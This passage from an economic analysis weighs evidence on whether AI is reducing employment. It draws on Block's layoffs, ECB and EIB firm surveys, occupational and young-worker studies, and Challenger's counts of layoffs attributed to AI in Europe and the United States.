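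The survey's timing is a stronger reason not to count it against the claim. The last SAFE interviews took place on 15 December 2025. If Block had been in the sample, its finance chief would have described staff numbers that autumn, when nearly all of the 4,000 people it later laid off still worked there. The survey would have counted Block as a heavy AI user that had made no such cut.

Anton Korinek, an economist who studies the effects of advanced AI, told Angelo in February that AI's effects on the job market in 2025 were "still quite ambiguous" but that its capabilities had "advanced rapidly in the past few months". If so, a survey from December could also have been out of date already. But Ahuja said Block's engineering output had been rising since September and described the cut as the result of a two-year process, so some of the gains that Block attributes to AI came before the survey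 interviews.

### What the survey does count against

The survey is much better evidence against the general claim that companies that use AI heavily end up with fewer people. After weighting, the share of heavy users that grew was 25 percentage points higher than the share that shrank. If shrinking had been the normal result by late 2025, more of them should have been losing staff than adding it. At most 37% can have shrunk, and only if all the others grew. Some firms always report no change, so the true share was probably well below that.

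This conclusion holds even if AI did not cause the growth. Heavy users may have been expanding because of strong demand or easy access to finance, but AI was still not displacing people fast enough to stop most of them from expanding, and cuts on Block's scale cannot have been normal. There is little evidence for large companies, since the December round included only about 30 that used AI heavily.

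Block says AI allowed it to cut its staff by 40%, but many other heavy users of AI are growing. The survey is therefore a reason to check whether something else about Block contributed to the layoffs.

Analysts questioned whether AI caused Block's layoffs without relying on the survey. In American Banker's *Is Block the first domino for AI-spurred layoffs?*, the payments consultant Eric Grover called the cuts a "long-overdue correction" to hiring during the pandemic. Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026), published three days before the March blog post, reported suspicions that companies were presenting ordinary cost-cutting as technological progress. Somebody who knows Block's hiring history learns little more about its layoffs from what small Dutch or German firms did that autumn.

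### From Block to other companies

Dorsey made the opposite inference, from Block to companies in general, when he predicted that most would make similar changes within a year. Fortune quoted Stephen Innes of SPI Asset Management, who called Block "a public case study" after years of debate about whether AI would affect jobs. If Block runs well with 6,000 people because AI does the work of those it laid off, that would show that at least one company can replace workers in this way.

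Block's case cannot show how many other companies could make similar cuts. Block had built its own AI agent and more than tripled its workforce in four years, and few companies have done both. Sanjay Sakhrani, an analyst at the investment bank Keefe, Bruyette & Woods, told American Banker that bold moves like Block's were "likely to be the exception rather than the norm" for some time.

Dorsey's forecast also implies enormous job losses if other companies cut as deeply as Block did. If companies employing half of all workers cut their staff by 40%, a fifth of jobs would disappear in about a year. The research firm Forrester expected AI and automation to eliminate about 6% of American jobs by 2030, and its competitor Gartner expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed by 2028. However, Dorsey wrote only of "similar structural changes", which could include much smaller cuts.

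His inference should work best for other payment companies. According to American Banker, customer support, disputes and chargebacks (payments that a bank reverses after a customer complains) account for almost a quarter of their costs. The consultant Richard Crone estimated that companies could now rely on AI for 30–50% of such labour-intensive work. Even if wages made up all of these costs, the saving would be about 7–12% of total costs. A payment company would also need deep cuts elsewhere, such as in engineering or management, to reduce its staff by 40%.

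Korinek told Angelo that after the first few companies have made job cuts, competition may push others to do the same. He was more cautious than Dorsey was in his forecast, saying only that Block's layoffs "may be the beginning" of such a trend.

Block could put pressure on competitors by cutting its prices. It expects to save $800–900 million a year, or about 7% of the gross profit it forecast for 2026. If it used all of this to lower its fees, competitors would have to find savings of their own, accept lower profits or lose customers. But Block also forecast a 54% rise in adjusted operating income, so it evidently planned to keep much of the money.

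Investors could pressure other companies sooner. Block's shares had fallen 76% in five years, then rose as much as 25% on news of the layoffs. *Dorsey's radical workforce reset may embolden CEOs* (Axios, 2026) argued that this reaction gave other chief executives permission, or even an incentive, to consider similar cuts. Aaron Press, a research director at the market research firm IDC, believed Block probably had some understanding of what AI could do for it. But he told American Banker he feared other companies would "cut first and claim that AI will make up the difference".

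Press's concern makes Dorsey's forecast harder to test. A chief executive who wants a higher share price can announce AI layoffs even if AI does none of the work, so a wave of such announcements would be weak evidence that AI was replacing people. By contrast, a company that cuts its prices because AI has lowered its costs can keep them low only if AI really does the work.

Companies may also find that they still need people for some of the work. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in August 2024 that AI had helped it shrink from about 5,000 employees to 3,800 in a year, mostly by not replacing people who left. In spring 2025, it began bringing in remote customer service workers on flexible terms, so that customers could always reach a person.

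SAFE provides some evidence that competition makes firms use AI more, but not that it makes them cut jobs. Chaloupka and colleagues found that peer pressure mainly affects established firms, which they think feel threatened by technologically advanced newcomers and by their most successful peers. They found no significant peer effect in manufacturing, trade or hospitality. The firms that used AI most intensively were more likely to aim for growth and innovation than for savings. Korinek may therefore be right that companies will follow their competitors in adopting AI, even if they do not copy Block's layoffs.

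Few banks seem to have followed Block so far. American Banker's *Bankers say AI is not eating jobs, yet* (2026) reports a survey of 206 bank executives. Only 3%, or about six people, said AI had led to workforce reductions at their firms, and another 28% said it was making their firms more efficient. American Banker warned that this might not last, but 3% is far from the majority that Dorsey predicted.

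Dorsey still held his view in August, when he said that other businesses could replicate Block's approach, according to Adams (2026), in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*. Five days later, IBTimes UK's *Laid Off in 2026* (2026) reported that technology companies had already laid off more people that year than in all of 2025. This fits his forecast better than the bank survey does, but the total does not separate cuts that AI made possible from other layoffs, and a few large employers can account for much of it. Amazon's January announcement alone covered 16,000 jobs, four times as many as Block's, but Amazon counts as only one company towards the majority that Dorsey forecast.

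## Do other studies of European firms and workers agree?

Most other studies agree that AI had not reduced employment at European firms by 2025. But studies using other data do not confirm the March blog post's finding that heavy users of AI are more likely than non-users to add staff. Expectations for the next few years are gloomier. More than a quarter of European employers in a 2026 survey reported job cuts linked to AI.

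### The European Investment Bank's survey

The closest comparison comes from economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, and the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lending arm. Every year the EIB surveys about 12,000 firms in the EU and 800 in the United States and asks, among other things, whether they use AI or big data analytics. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) linked the answers to the firms' financial statements. They found that AI raised output per worker by 4% on average and did not reduce employment.

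On this estimate, a firm with 100 employees and an output of €10 million would produce €10.4 million with the same 100 people. If AI had displaced workers instead, the firm might have produced €10 million with 96. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to "capital deepening", meaning each employee has more equipment and software to work with. They also found that workers at firms with AI earned higher wages.

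Successful firms may be more likely to adopt AI, so the researchers needed an instrumental variable, something that affects adoption but has no other connection with a firm's results. Raymond and Dillon used contract review dates, and Aldasoro and colleagues used American firms.

They matched each European firm with American firms in the same sector that were similar in size, investment, innovation, management and financing. They used the share of those American firms that had adopted AI to measure how well the technology suited that type of firm. A regional government grant or an unusually good year might lead a Spanish manufacturer to buy AI, but neither affects how many similar manufacturers in Ohio use it.

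An invented example shows how this produces an estimate. Suppose 60% of the American counterparts of one group of European firms use AI, and 30% of the counterparts of a second group do. In Europe, 40% of the first group and 30% of the second use AI, and output per worker is 0.4% higher in the first. If AI accounts for that whole difference, ten extra adopters per 100 firms raised the group's average by 0.4%, so each adopter's output per worker must have risen by about 4%. If the average number of employees is the same in both groups, the estimated effect on employment is zero.

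The estimate is weakest in assuming that AI accounts for the whole difference in productivity. The study matches a well-managed, innovative European firm with similar American firms, which probably use more AI. But the European firm would also tend to be more productive without AI. The estimate is therefore reliable only if the statistical model removes the direct effect of good management and innovation. Aldasoro and colleagues controlled for country, sector, year and several financial variables, which may not be enough.

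In a column quoted in Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*, the researchers report that the matched European and American firms were "virtually identical" on the main characteristics they could observe. That shows the matching worked, but it doesn't answer this objection, because close matching pairs well-run European firms with well-run American ones. With only 800 American firms available, many European firms must also have shared counterparts.

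The employment result is also limited because a method that can barely detect a 4% change in productivity would probably miss a 1% change in staff.

### Two different 4% figures

The 4% from the EIB data is easy to confuse with the 4% in the March blog post, since both describe European firms that use AI.

| | Lebastard and Sondermann | Aldasoro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is higher | The chance that a firm added staff | Output per worker |
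| By how much | About 4 percentage points | 4% |
| At which firms | Significant users of AI | All firms that had adopted AI |
| Effect by firm size | Small firms account for it | Largest at medium and large firms |
| Result for employment | More likely to grow | No significant change |

In an analysis reposted by EACCNY, ECB economists wrote that the EIB result "aligns with" the finding on heavy users. The two are compatible, but the EIB result is closer to another finding in the March blog post. Lebastard and Sondermann found no significant difference in employment between non-users and AI users as a whole, and Aldasoro and colleagues found the same for adopters as a whole. The published results from Aldasoro and colleagues do not separate heavy users from other adopters, so they neither support nor contradict the four points.

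The definitions of use differ as well. In the EIB survey, 45% of large firms and 24% of firms with 10–49 employees used AI. In SAFE, almost 90% of large firms and 60% of firms with fewer than ten employees did. The EIB data are older, and the survey's question about technologies used in a firm's operations probably leaves out many firms where a few people sometimes use a chatbot.

The productivity gains from AI are largest at medium and large firms, but small firms account for the hiring. This casts doubt on the idea that heavy users hire because AI makes them more productive, since the same firms should then show gains in both productivity and staff. Small firms that use AI heavily may instead be growing for other reasons, such as strong demand, or may need extra people before AI makes them more productive.

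Lebastard and Sondermann suggest that firms need new workers to start using AI. SAFE figures in Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) give this only limited support. Of the firms planning AI-related investment over the next 12 months, 49% intended to buy technology and software and 46% to train employees, but only 12% to recruit AI specialists. Firms might still hire other staff to keep the old system running while they switch to AI.

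For large companies such as Block, the EIB study is more informative than SAFE, which included only about 30 large firms with significant AI use. The EIB study suggests that large European firms became more productive without, on average, cutting staff. With the 4% productivity gain it found, a company with 10,000 employees could do the same work with about 385 fewer people, while Block cut more than 4,000. But the study, published in January 2026, measures the earlier effects of AI at a typical adopter, and Block says its gains came from recent tools that it had largely built itself.

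### What happened in exposed occupations?

Lebastard and Sondermann write that their results are consistent with most of the few European studies of current and near-term effects. They cite two of these studies in a footnote. *New Technologies and Jobs in Europe*, by Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues (2024), is one of them. It covers 16 European countries from 2011 to 2019 and first appeared as a working paper in 2023.

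Albanesi and colleagues studied occupations rather than firms. They estimated how far AI could do the tasks in each one and found that the most exposed occupations had, on average, grown as a share of all employment. Economic Policy's *Reports of artificial intelligence ending human labour may be greatly exaggerated*, a summary of their paper, adds that the link between exposure and employment share was positive in all but a few countries, though its strength varied widely. Earlier computerisation, by contrast, had reduced the share of medium-skilled jobs.

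The study only weakly supports a finding about AI use in late 2025. Its data end about three years before the release of ChatGPT, so they cover machine learning and image recognition but not chatbots that write text or code. The study also measures occupations' exposure to AI rather than workers' use of it. An exposed occupation such as accounting could grow because companies faced more complicated tax rules, even if few accountants had used AI.

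The other paper in the footnote, Guarascio and Reljic's *AI and employment in Europe* (*Economics Letters*, 2025), also appeared before the SAFE interviews of December 2025, so it can't show what has happened since.

Danish records provide better evidence on chatbots. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including software developers, accountants and customer support staff, in late 2023 and 2024. They linked the answers to administrative records of pay and hours, then compared how these changed for chatbot users and non-users, and at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that didn't. They found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

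This is stronger evidence than a single round of SAFE because Humlum and Vestergaard compared the same people before and after chatbots arrived, using records that do not depend on a manager's judgement. It suggests that chatbots had neither created nor destroyed much work in these occupations by 2024. It does not cover the AI agents that Block describes, which carry out whole tasks. It could also miss a fall in the hiring of beginners, which would have little effect on the pay and hours of people already employed.

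### Why one year and five years can give different answers

Firms' expectations in the ifo Institute's survey and the March blog post seem to conflict, but both could be right. More than a quarter of German firms in the ifo survey expected AI to lead to job cuts within five years, according to RTÉ. In the blog post, euro area firms planning to invest in AI were more likely than others to expect a larger workforce within one year.

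Suppose 25% of firms will each make one AI-related cut over the next five years, spread evenly over time. In any one quarter, just over 1% of firms would make such a cut, or four or five of the 354 significant users in SAFE's December round. If most of the cuts came in the fourth and fifth years, SAFE might have found none.

The same firm can also grow first and shrink later. Lebastard and Sondermann suggest that some firms hire people to introduce AI while "maintaining their existing production processes". Such hiring is temporary, because a firm that has tested its new system will eventually want to stop paying for the old one. Suppose a parcel company has 100 people handling complaints. In the first year it hires four more to set up an AI system, while the original 100 carry on as before. Over the next four years the system takes over part of their work, and the company leaves five posts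 a year empty when people resign or retire. Staff numbers rise from 100 to 104, then fall to 84. A manager at this company could truthfully predict growth over one year and cuts over five years.

The two surveys also measured different things. In SAFE, firms forecast their total number of employees, whatever the cause of the change, while ifo asked about the effect of AI. A company that expects AI to eliminate 20 accounting jobs and a new warehouse to add 50 would forecast growth in SAFE and AI-related cuts in ifo's survey.

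The ifo result is only a forecast from one country, and a count of firms does not show how many jobs they expect to lose. But it is a good reason not to extend the March blog post's result beyond the following year.

Some European employers say they have already made job cuts linked to AI. The employment law firm Littler surveyed nearly 500 executives, lawyers and human resources leaders across Europe, according to Hürriyet Daily News. In 2026, 28% reported workforce cuts linked to actual or anticipated use of AI, up from 13% in 2025, and 32% reported reduced hiring for the same reason.

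These figures are hard to compare with SAFE's. Littler did not draw a random sample from a business register, and people who deal with employment law may be more likely to work at large or restructuring companies. "Anticipated" use also includes firms that cut jobs before AI could do the work. As with ifo's question, a firm could report AI-related cuts while growing overall. Even so, the share more than doubled in a year, which is a reason to doubt that SAFE's result from December 2025 still holds.

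### What workers have told the ECB

The ECB also asks workers about AI in its Consumer Expectations Survey. David Sondermann, who co-wrote the March blog post, used the survey in an August post, *AI adoption and the productivity promise* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) reports a sample of about 20,000 people in 11 countries. The share who used AI for work rose from 26% in 2024 to 41% in 2025 and 52% in 2026.

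The median user reported saving three hours a week, or about 7.7% of working time. Of all workers, 48.8% both used AI and saved time with it, so if each of them saved the median amount, the whole workforce would save about 4% of its working hours. But Human Progress' *AI use reaches a majority of workers in Europe*, which quotes the post, notes that a small number of users reported very large savings, which would raise the average.

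Saved hours do not translate directly into fewer jobs. The survey figures imply a working week of about 39 hours, so 13 people would each have to save three hours to free up one full-time post. Their work would also have to be similar enough for 12 of them to do it all. At a design studio with six employees, the savings would add up to less than half a post, but a call centre with 1,300 could manage with 100 fewer people. This may help explain why small firms that use AI don't cut staff, although it doesn't explain why they hire.

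In November, the ECB published a second post on workers, *AI, jobs and prices* (2026), which iefimerida's *ΕΚΤ* (2026) credits to Dimitris Georgarakos, Geoff Kenny and Justus Meyer. It reports that weekly use of AI at work was 44% in August. The earlier figure of 52% also includes people who use AI less often, so the two figures don't show a decline.

Of those who used AI at work, 56% said they completed more work and 47% said the quality of their work had improved. Users who did not get more done most often blamed the time it took to check and correct the results. Respondents were more likely to expect AI to increase their risk of losing their job in the coming year than to raise their household's income or improve their job opportunities.

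That ranking does not mean that most workers expect to lose their jobs. *AI adoption and employment prospects* (Dias Da Silva and Weißler, 2025) reports an earlier ECB survey in which some workers feared this but most did not. Workers' fears are also weak evidence of displacement, because workers may be reacting to news of layoffs like Block's and would often not know about plans to leave posts empty.

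Workers also seem to underestimate how common AI is. They expected 46% of people in their sector to use it within five years, according to Business Quarter, although 44% of respondents already used it every week. SAFE found that firms make a similar mistake about their competitors. If people misjudge how widely others use AI today, their forecasts of its effect on jobs deserve some caution too.

### What ECB officials have said since March

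In his speech of 23 March, Lane cited the EIB study as evidence that AI had raised productivity in the EU without harming employment. Like Lebastard and Sondermann, he cautioned against applying American evidence directly to Europe. He said the net effect on jobs would depend partly on how fast firms adopt AI and how easily workers can move between employers. The speed of adoption is relevant to the 4% finding because a firm that needs fewer people can leave posts empty if the change takes ten years, but may have to dismiss staff if it takes one year.

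Lane noted that the share of workers using AI had risen from about a quarter to 40% in one year, while the internet and personal computers had taken about a decade to reach similar levels. But starting to use a chatbot is easier than reorganising a company around it. Chaloupka and colleagues wrote in June that intensive use, which they expect to bring the larger economic gains, was still rare.

The ECB returned to the subject in two speeches, *AI adoption in Europe* (2026) on 30 October and another by Boris Vujčić on 4 December. Stanciuc's *ECB's Boris Vujčić says fast AI adoption could lift euro area productivity* (2026) identifies Vujčić as the bank's vice-president. Citing ECB staff estimates, he said broad adoption could add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Slower adoption would roughly halve that gain, according to EconoTimes' *ECB's Vujčić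 says AI could lift euro area productivity growth* (2026).

Over ten years, the higher estimate amounts to a total gain of 3–4%. A company that made a cut like Block's would need a gain of about 67% to do the same work. If most companies managed that within a year or two, the ECB's estimate would be far too low. The estimate is a forecast, so it cannot show that Dorsey is wrong, but the bank's economists evidently expect a much smaller change than the one Block described.

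### Which findings are independent of SAFE?

Several publications that seem to confirm the March blog post use the same interviews. Ferrando and colleagues, Chaloupka and colleagues, and Santos and Molica all analysed the December 2025 survey round. In August, Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reported that an ECB study had found no evidence of AI-related job losses. That study was Ferrando and colleagues' paper, so the news was eight months old. Il Sole 24 Ore's report that 99% of intensive users planned to keep investing in AI also comes from the December round.

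These analyses can show whether the result depends on a particular statistical model, but not whether it depends on which firms took part. If the 354 significant users happened to include a dozen more growing firms than usual, every paper that used the round would show the same exaggerated link. A later round with the same question on AI use would be a better test, but the ECB's June and July analyses still relied on the December answers.

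The EIB study, the occupational data, the Danish records, and the ifo and Littler surveys are independent of SAFE. The ECB's surveys of workers are too, although Sondermann worked on both. The conversations Lane mentioned, in which managers at very large companies cited AI as a reason for a weak employment outlook, are also independent of SAFE. Of these sources, only the EIB study measures how AI affects the number of people a firm employs, and it found no significant change.

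## What does the American evidence show?

AI has not visibly reduced total employment in the United States. But employment has fallen in jobs that AI could take over and risen in others, and young people in exposed occupations have fared worst. American employers attributed more than twice as many layoffs to AI in 2026 as in 2025.

### Why Europe and the United States may differ

American results could differ from European ones because of industry mix and dismissal rules, as well as the differences in AI investment and adoption that Lebastard and Sondermann name.

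Investment is the clearest difference. American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1% of the country's economic output, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Spending on that scale creates jobs before any software replaces workers. Goldman Sachs economists estimate that construction work connected with data centres has added 319,000 jobs since 2022, beyond the general trend in construction. A survey comparing AI users with non-users could miss these jobs or even credit them to the non-users, because a company that builds data centres may not use AI itself.

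It is less clear that American firms use AI more widely than euro-area firms. The US Census Bureau finds that 25% of American workplaces use it. Eurostat's and SAFE's figures for the euro area are very different, and the American figure falls between them, so we can't tell which region is ahead. Moder and Pommer expect AI to affect jobs earlier in the United States because some of the most advanced early adopters are there. If they are right, American data may show how AI will affect European jobs in a few years.

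AI could change total employment differently in two countries with different mixes of industries, even if it had the same effect on any given industry in both. Suppose AI cuts employment by 5% in software and raises it by 1% everywhere else. Total employment would rise by 0.4% in a country with a tenth of its workers in software and fall by 0.2% in a country with a fifth.

American employers, like European ones, have mostly been waiting for people to leave rather than dismissing them. Moder and Pommer also describe the American labour market as relatively flexible, which would suggest more dismissals there than in Europe. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs describes a "low-hire, low-fire" job market and expects it to last another year. Dismissal rules may therefore explain less of the difference than people often assume.

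### Jobs that AI could take over

In their June 2026 analysis, Moder and Pommer compared occupations instead of firms. They used an index that rates how much of an occupation's work AI could do, then lowers the rating where AI is more likely to assist people than replace them. For example, a programmer and a computer science teacher are equally exposed to AI, but the teacher's risk of replacement is lower.

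Between 2019 and 2025, employment in high-risk occupations, such as economist and graphic designer, fell by more than 4% on average. In low-risk occupations, such as electrician and high school teacher, it rose by 13%. The share of Americans working in high-risk jobs fell from 35% to 33%.

Some of this gap could have nothing to do with AI. Order picking in factories is a high-risk job, for example, but if manufacturers move production abroad, order pickers lose their jobs along with everybody else. Moder and Pommer therefore compared the change in employment since 2019 in high-risk and low-risk occupations while adjusting for how each industry had fared, a method called difference-in-differences. The gap was still about 15 percentage points, compared with about 17 in the simple averages, so differences between industries seem to explain little of it.

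The 15 points are the difference in growth between high-risk and low-risk jobs. The result would have been the same if high-risk jobs had grown by 2% and low-risk jobs by 17%. Moder and Pommer consider the evidence on total employment inconclusive. They also found no significant effect on pay.

The method has two weaknesses as evidence about AI. First, Moder and Pommer start from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so their gap includes the effects of the pandemic and any effects of older kinds of AI, though they report that it widened faster after ChatGPT's release. Second, they know which jobs AI could do but not which employers use it, so anything else that affected the same occupations would look like an effect of AI. Remote working is one candidate, because AI can help with many of the jobs that people can do from home. Moder and Pommer cite a 2026 paper by Lambert and Schindler that questions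 the evidence on junior workers for this reason.

The number of these jobs can fall without more people being out of work. Moder and Pommer mention a study by Massenkoff and McCrory, published by the AI company Anthropic, that found no significant rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations. People may have moved to other jobs or never entered these occupations.

Moder and Pommer also cite *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), which links occupations to firms. In it, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues found that American firms adopting AI increased total employment, while demand for workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell. The bookkeeping business described earlier followed the same pattern. The hiring that Lebastard and Sondermann found among significant users of AI could hide similar losses.

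### What executives say about their own firms

*Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The researchers asked whether AI had affected employment at the executives' firms, a question SAFE's interviewers did not ask. Of these firms, 69% used AI. The interviews ran from November 2025 to January 2026, overlapping with SAFE's December round.

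Nine in ten executives said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the previous three years. These answers are judgements, because executives can't observe how many people they would have employed without AI. But the answers make it less likely that AI had caused either much of the growth at AI-using firms or many job losses.

The same executives expected more change over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%, or seven jobs at a company with 1,000 employees.

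That average covers very different expectations. In *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, about 60% of firms expected no effect on jobs, about 15% expected a reduction of less than 5%, and only around 5% expected a larger one. So very few executives were planning anything like Block's 40% cut just before Dorsey predicted that most companies would follow his example. However, the interviews ended before Block's announcement, and some of these executives may have changed their minds since.

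Employees were more optimistic, expecting AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over the same three years, according to Yotzov and colleagues. Executives know more about hiring plans, so their forecast probably deserves more weight, though neither group has a record of predicting AI's effects.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most widely discussed American finding comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used payroll records. Employment had fallen for people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment for older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

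The records come from ADP, which handles payroll for American employers. In an August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how far a language model could do their tasks and divided them into five groups.

Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. In the other three groups, it had grown by about 10%. For every 100 young people who worked in the exposed occupations in 2022, there were now 89. There would have been 110 if employment in those occupations had grown as fast as in the others. The study's headline figure of 19% is the shortfall of 21 as a share of 110.

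Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 6% in the whole sample, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of economy-wide job losses. Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than letting more of them go. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

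Earlier versions of the research put the decline at 13% and then 16%, but those figures aren't directly comparable with the 19% because they came from a statistical model that adjusted for events at each firm. By the simpler measure behind the 19%, the gap has widened by four points in 11 months, from 15% in July 2025.

In a January paper, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) accept that young people in these occupations are struggling, but argue that the main cause is interest rates rather than AI. They argue that employment in AI-exposed jobs began to fall months before ChatGPT came out. By then, the Federal Reserve had begun to raise interest rates, which rose by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and summer 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026). A company that postpones expansion because of higher rates will find it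 easier to stop hiring beginners than to dismiss experienced staff.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen partly conceded the point about timing in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). They compared young people in more and less exposed occupations at the same firm in the same month, so that a general hiring freeze at a technology company would affect both groups and cancel out. With this stricter comparison, the decline became significant only in 2024, which suggests that other causes probably account for at least part of the earlier fall.

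They did not accept that interest rates explained the whole gap. Occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but is little exposed to AI. The gap also kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Iscenko and Curto Millet have more difficulty explaining this widening than the initial fall, although firms can take a long time to resume hiring.

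Other doubts remain. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that the stricter same-firm estimates now depend more on modeling choices. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that the gap, whatever it is, is "not going away."

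Still, other studies support the idea that AI reduces the hiring of beginners. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, says other researchers have found similar declines in the United States and the United Kingdom. Raymond and Dillon's study of GitHub Copilot, which has a stronger design, also found less hiring of junior programmers.

### AI washing and the layoff counts

A company that blames a layoff on AI may be telling the truth, guessing about the future or looking for a respectable excuse. Sam Altman called the excuse "AI washing", but he also said that AI was displacing some workers. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics expressed a similar suspicion in January 2026, and a headline in Fortune's *Layoffs* summed up the firm's view of AI layoffs as "corporate fiction".

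Employers have reasons to attribute layoffs to AI. Admitting that they hired too many people suggests bad management, and saying that customers are leaving frightens investors, whereas citing AI suggests that the company is ahead of its competitors. Productivity offers a rough check on this explanation. If many companies had replaced staff with AI and still produced as much, their output per worker should have jumped, but nine in ten of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey had seen no effect on productivity. This is evidence against widespread replacement by the beginning of 2026. It does not show which companies explained their layoffs honestly, because the remaining tenth of firms could include many of those making cuts.

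The most widely quoted count of such layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off employees find new work. Every month it totals the job cuts US employers have announced and sorts them by the reason given. The figures below take its totals from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and its AI counts from the firm's *Challenger Report* (2025), Lichtenberg and the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

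| Period | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | Share attributed to AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 71,321 | 6,280 | 9 |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40 |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3 |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28 |
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5 |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21 |

Layoffs that employers attributed to AI rose by 160% in a year when all announced layoffs fell by 41%. More than half of the overall fall came from government, which had made unusually large cuts in 2025. The figures would be the same whether employers blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway or AI replaced more workers while other layoffs fell.

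The monthly numbers also swing too much to track the spread of a technology. Job cuts attributed to AI fell to about a thirtieth of their May level by October, then rose to about half of it in November. AI's ability to replace people cannot have changed that much in those months. A few large announcements dominate each month. In November, consumer goods companies announced 16,807 cuts, the most of any industry, and Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030. CFi.CN reports that the company will use automation to make the reduction. That plan probably accounts for much of November's AI total, although many of the affected employees may keep their jobs for years.

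For the same reason, the November total has little to do with that month's poor employment figures. Challenger counts job cuts when employers announce them, while government statisticians count jobs only once they are gone. The United States lost 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, though unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

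The kind of company that cites AI has also changed. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing it and connecting it to long-term plans for their work, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). A long-term plan is easier to check later than a vague reference to efficiency. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger's firm and the labour data company Lightcast similarly advise employers that cite AI to name the work it changes.

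An employer that honestly attributes layoffs to AI may mean that it needed the money for AI, rather than that AI now does the work. Andy Challenger told CBS News in April that, whether or not AI was replacing people's jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles". If one company dismisses 500 people to pay for data centres and another dismisses 500 support workers because a chatbot now resolves their cases, Challenger counts both the same way.

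The count misses jobs that disappear without an announcement. Lichtenberg mentions hiring freezes, vacancies that employers never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. If Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right that young people are suffering mainly from reduced hiring, the count includes almost none of that loss. An employer who fears bad publicity may also replace people with AI but give another reason.

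Goldman Sachs keeps its own count, which Lichtenberg reported on 4 December. It found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, somewhat more than Challenger's count of about 193,000. Lichtenberg wrote that the layoff count had "gone flat", but his latest figure was for October. Challenger's November figure, published on 3 December, was more than 16 times as high.

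Lichtenberg cites the 208,000 layoffs alongside the 319,000 additional construction jobs but warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. The first is a total of layoffs announced over three and a half years, and the second is an estimate of how far employment has risen above a trend, so the difference of 111,000 does not measure jobs created by AI. The construction jobs also end when the buildings are finished.

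Goldman's estimate of AI's net effect is more useful in principle, because it is meant to include jobs that employers never filled. As of June, Goldman put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in industries affected by AI. The cuts that employers attributed to AI in Challenger's count averaged about 13,000 a month in 2026. The similarity does not confirm either figure, because Goldman's depends on a model and Challenger's on the reasons employers chose to give.

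### How these findings fit together

Lichtenberg reports another Goldman result, that American industries that use more AI have had weaker growth in jobs outside manufacturing and higher unemployment. This seems to conflict with both the March blog post and the study by Ramp and Revelio Labs, which covers American firms.

A firm can grow while its industry shrinks, and an invented example shows how the other measures can also diverge. Two companies each employ 100 people, 40 of them in customer support, and half of the support staff are under 26. One company starts using AI. It does not replace six young support workers who leave, but wins customers from its rival and hires ten people in sales and delivery. The rival, which uses no AI, lays off two young support workers because it has lost business, and tells the press that AI is transforming the industry.

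| What a researcher counts | Before | After | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 200 | 202 | +1 |
| Employees of the company that uses AI | 100 | 104 | +4 |
| Employees of the company that doesn't | 100 | 98 | −2 |
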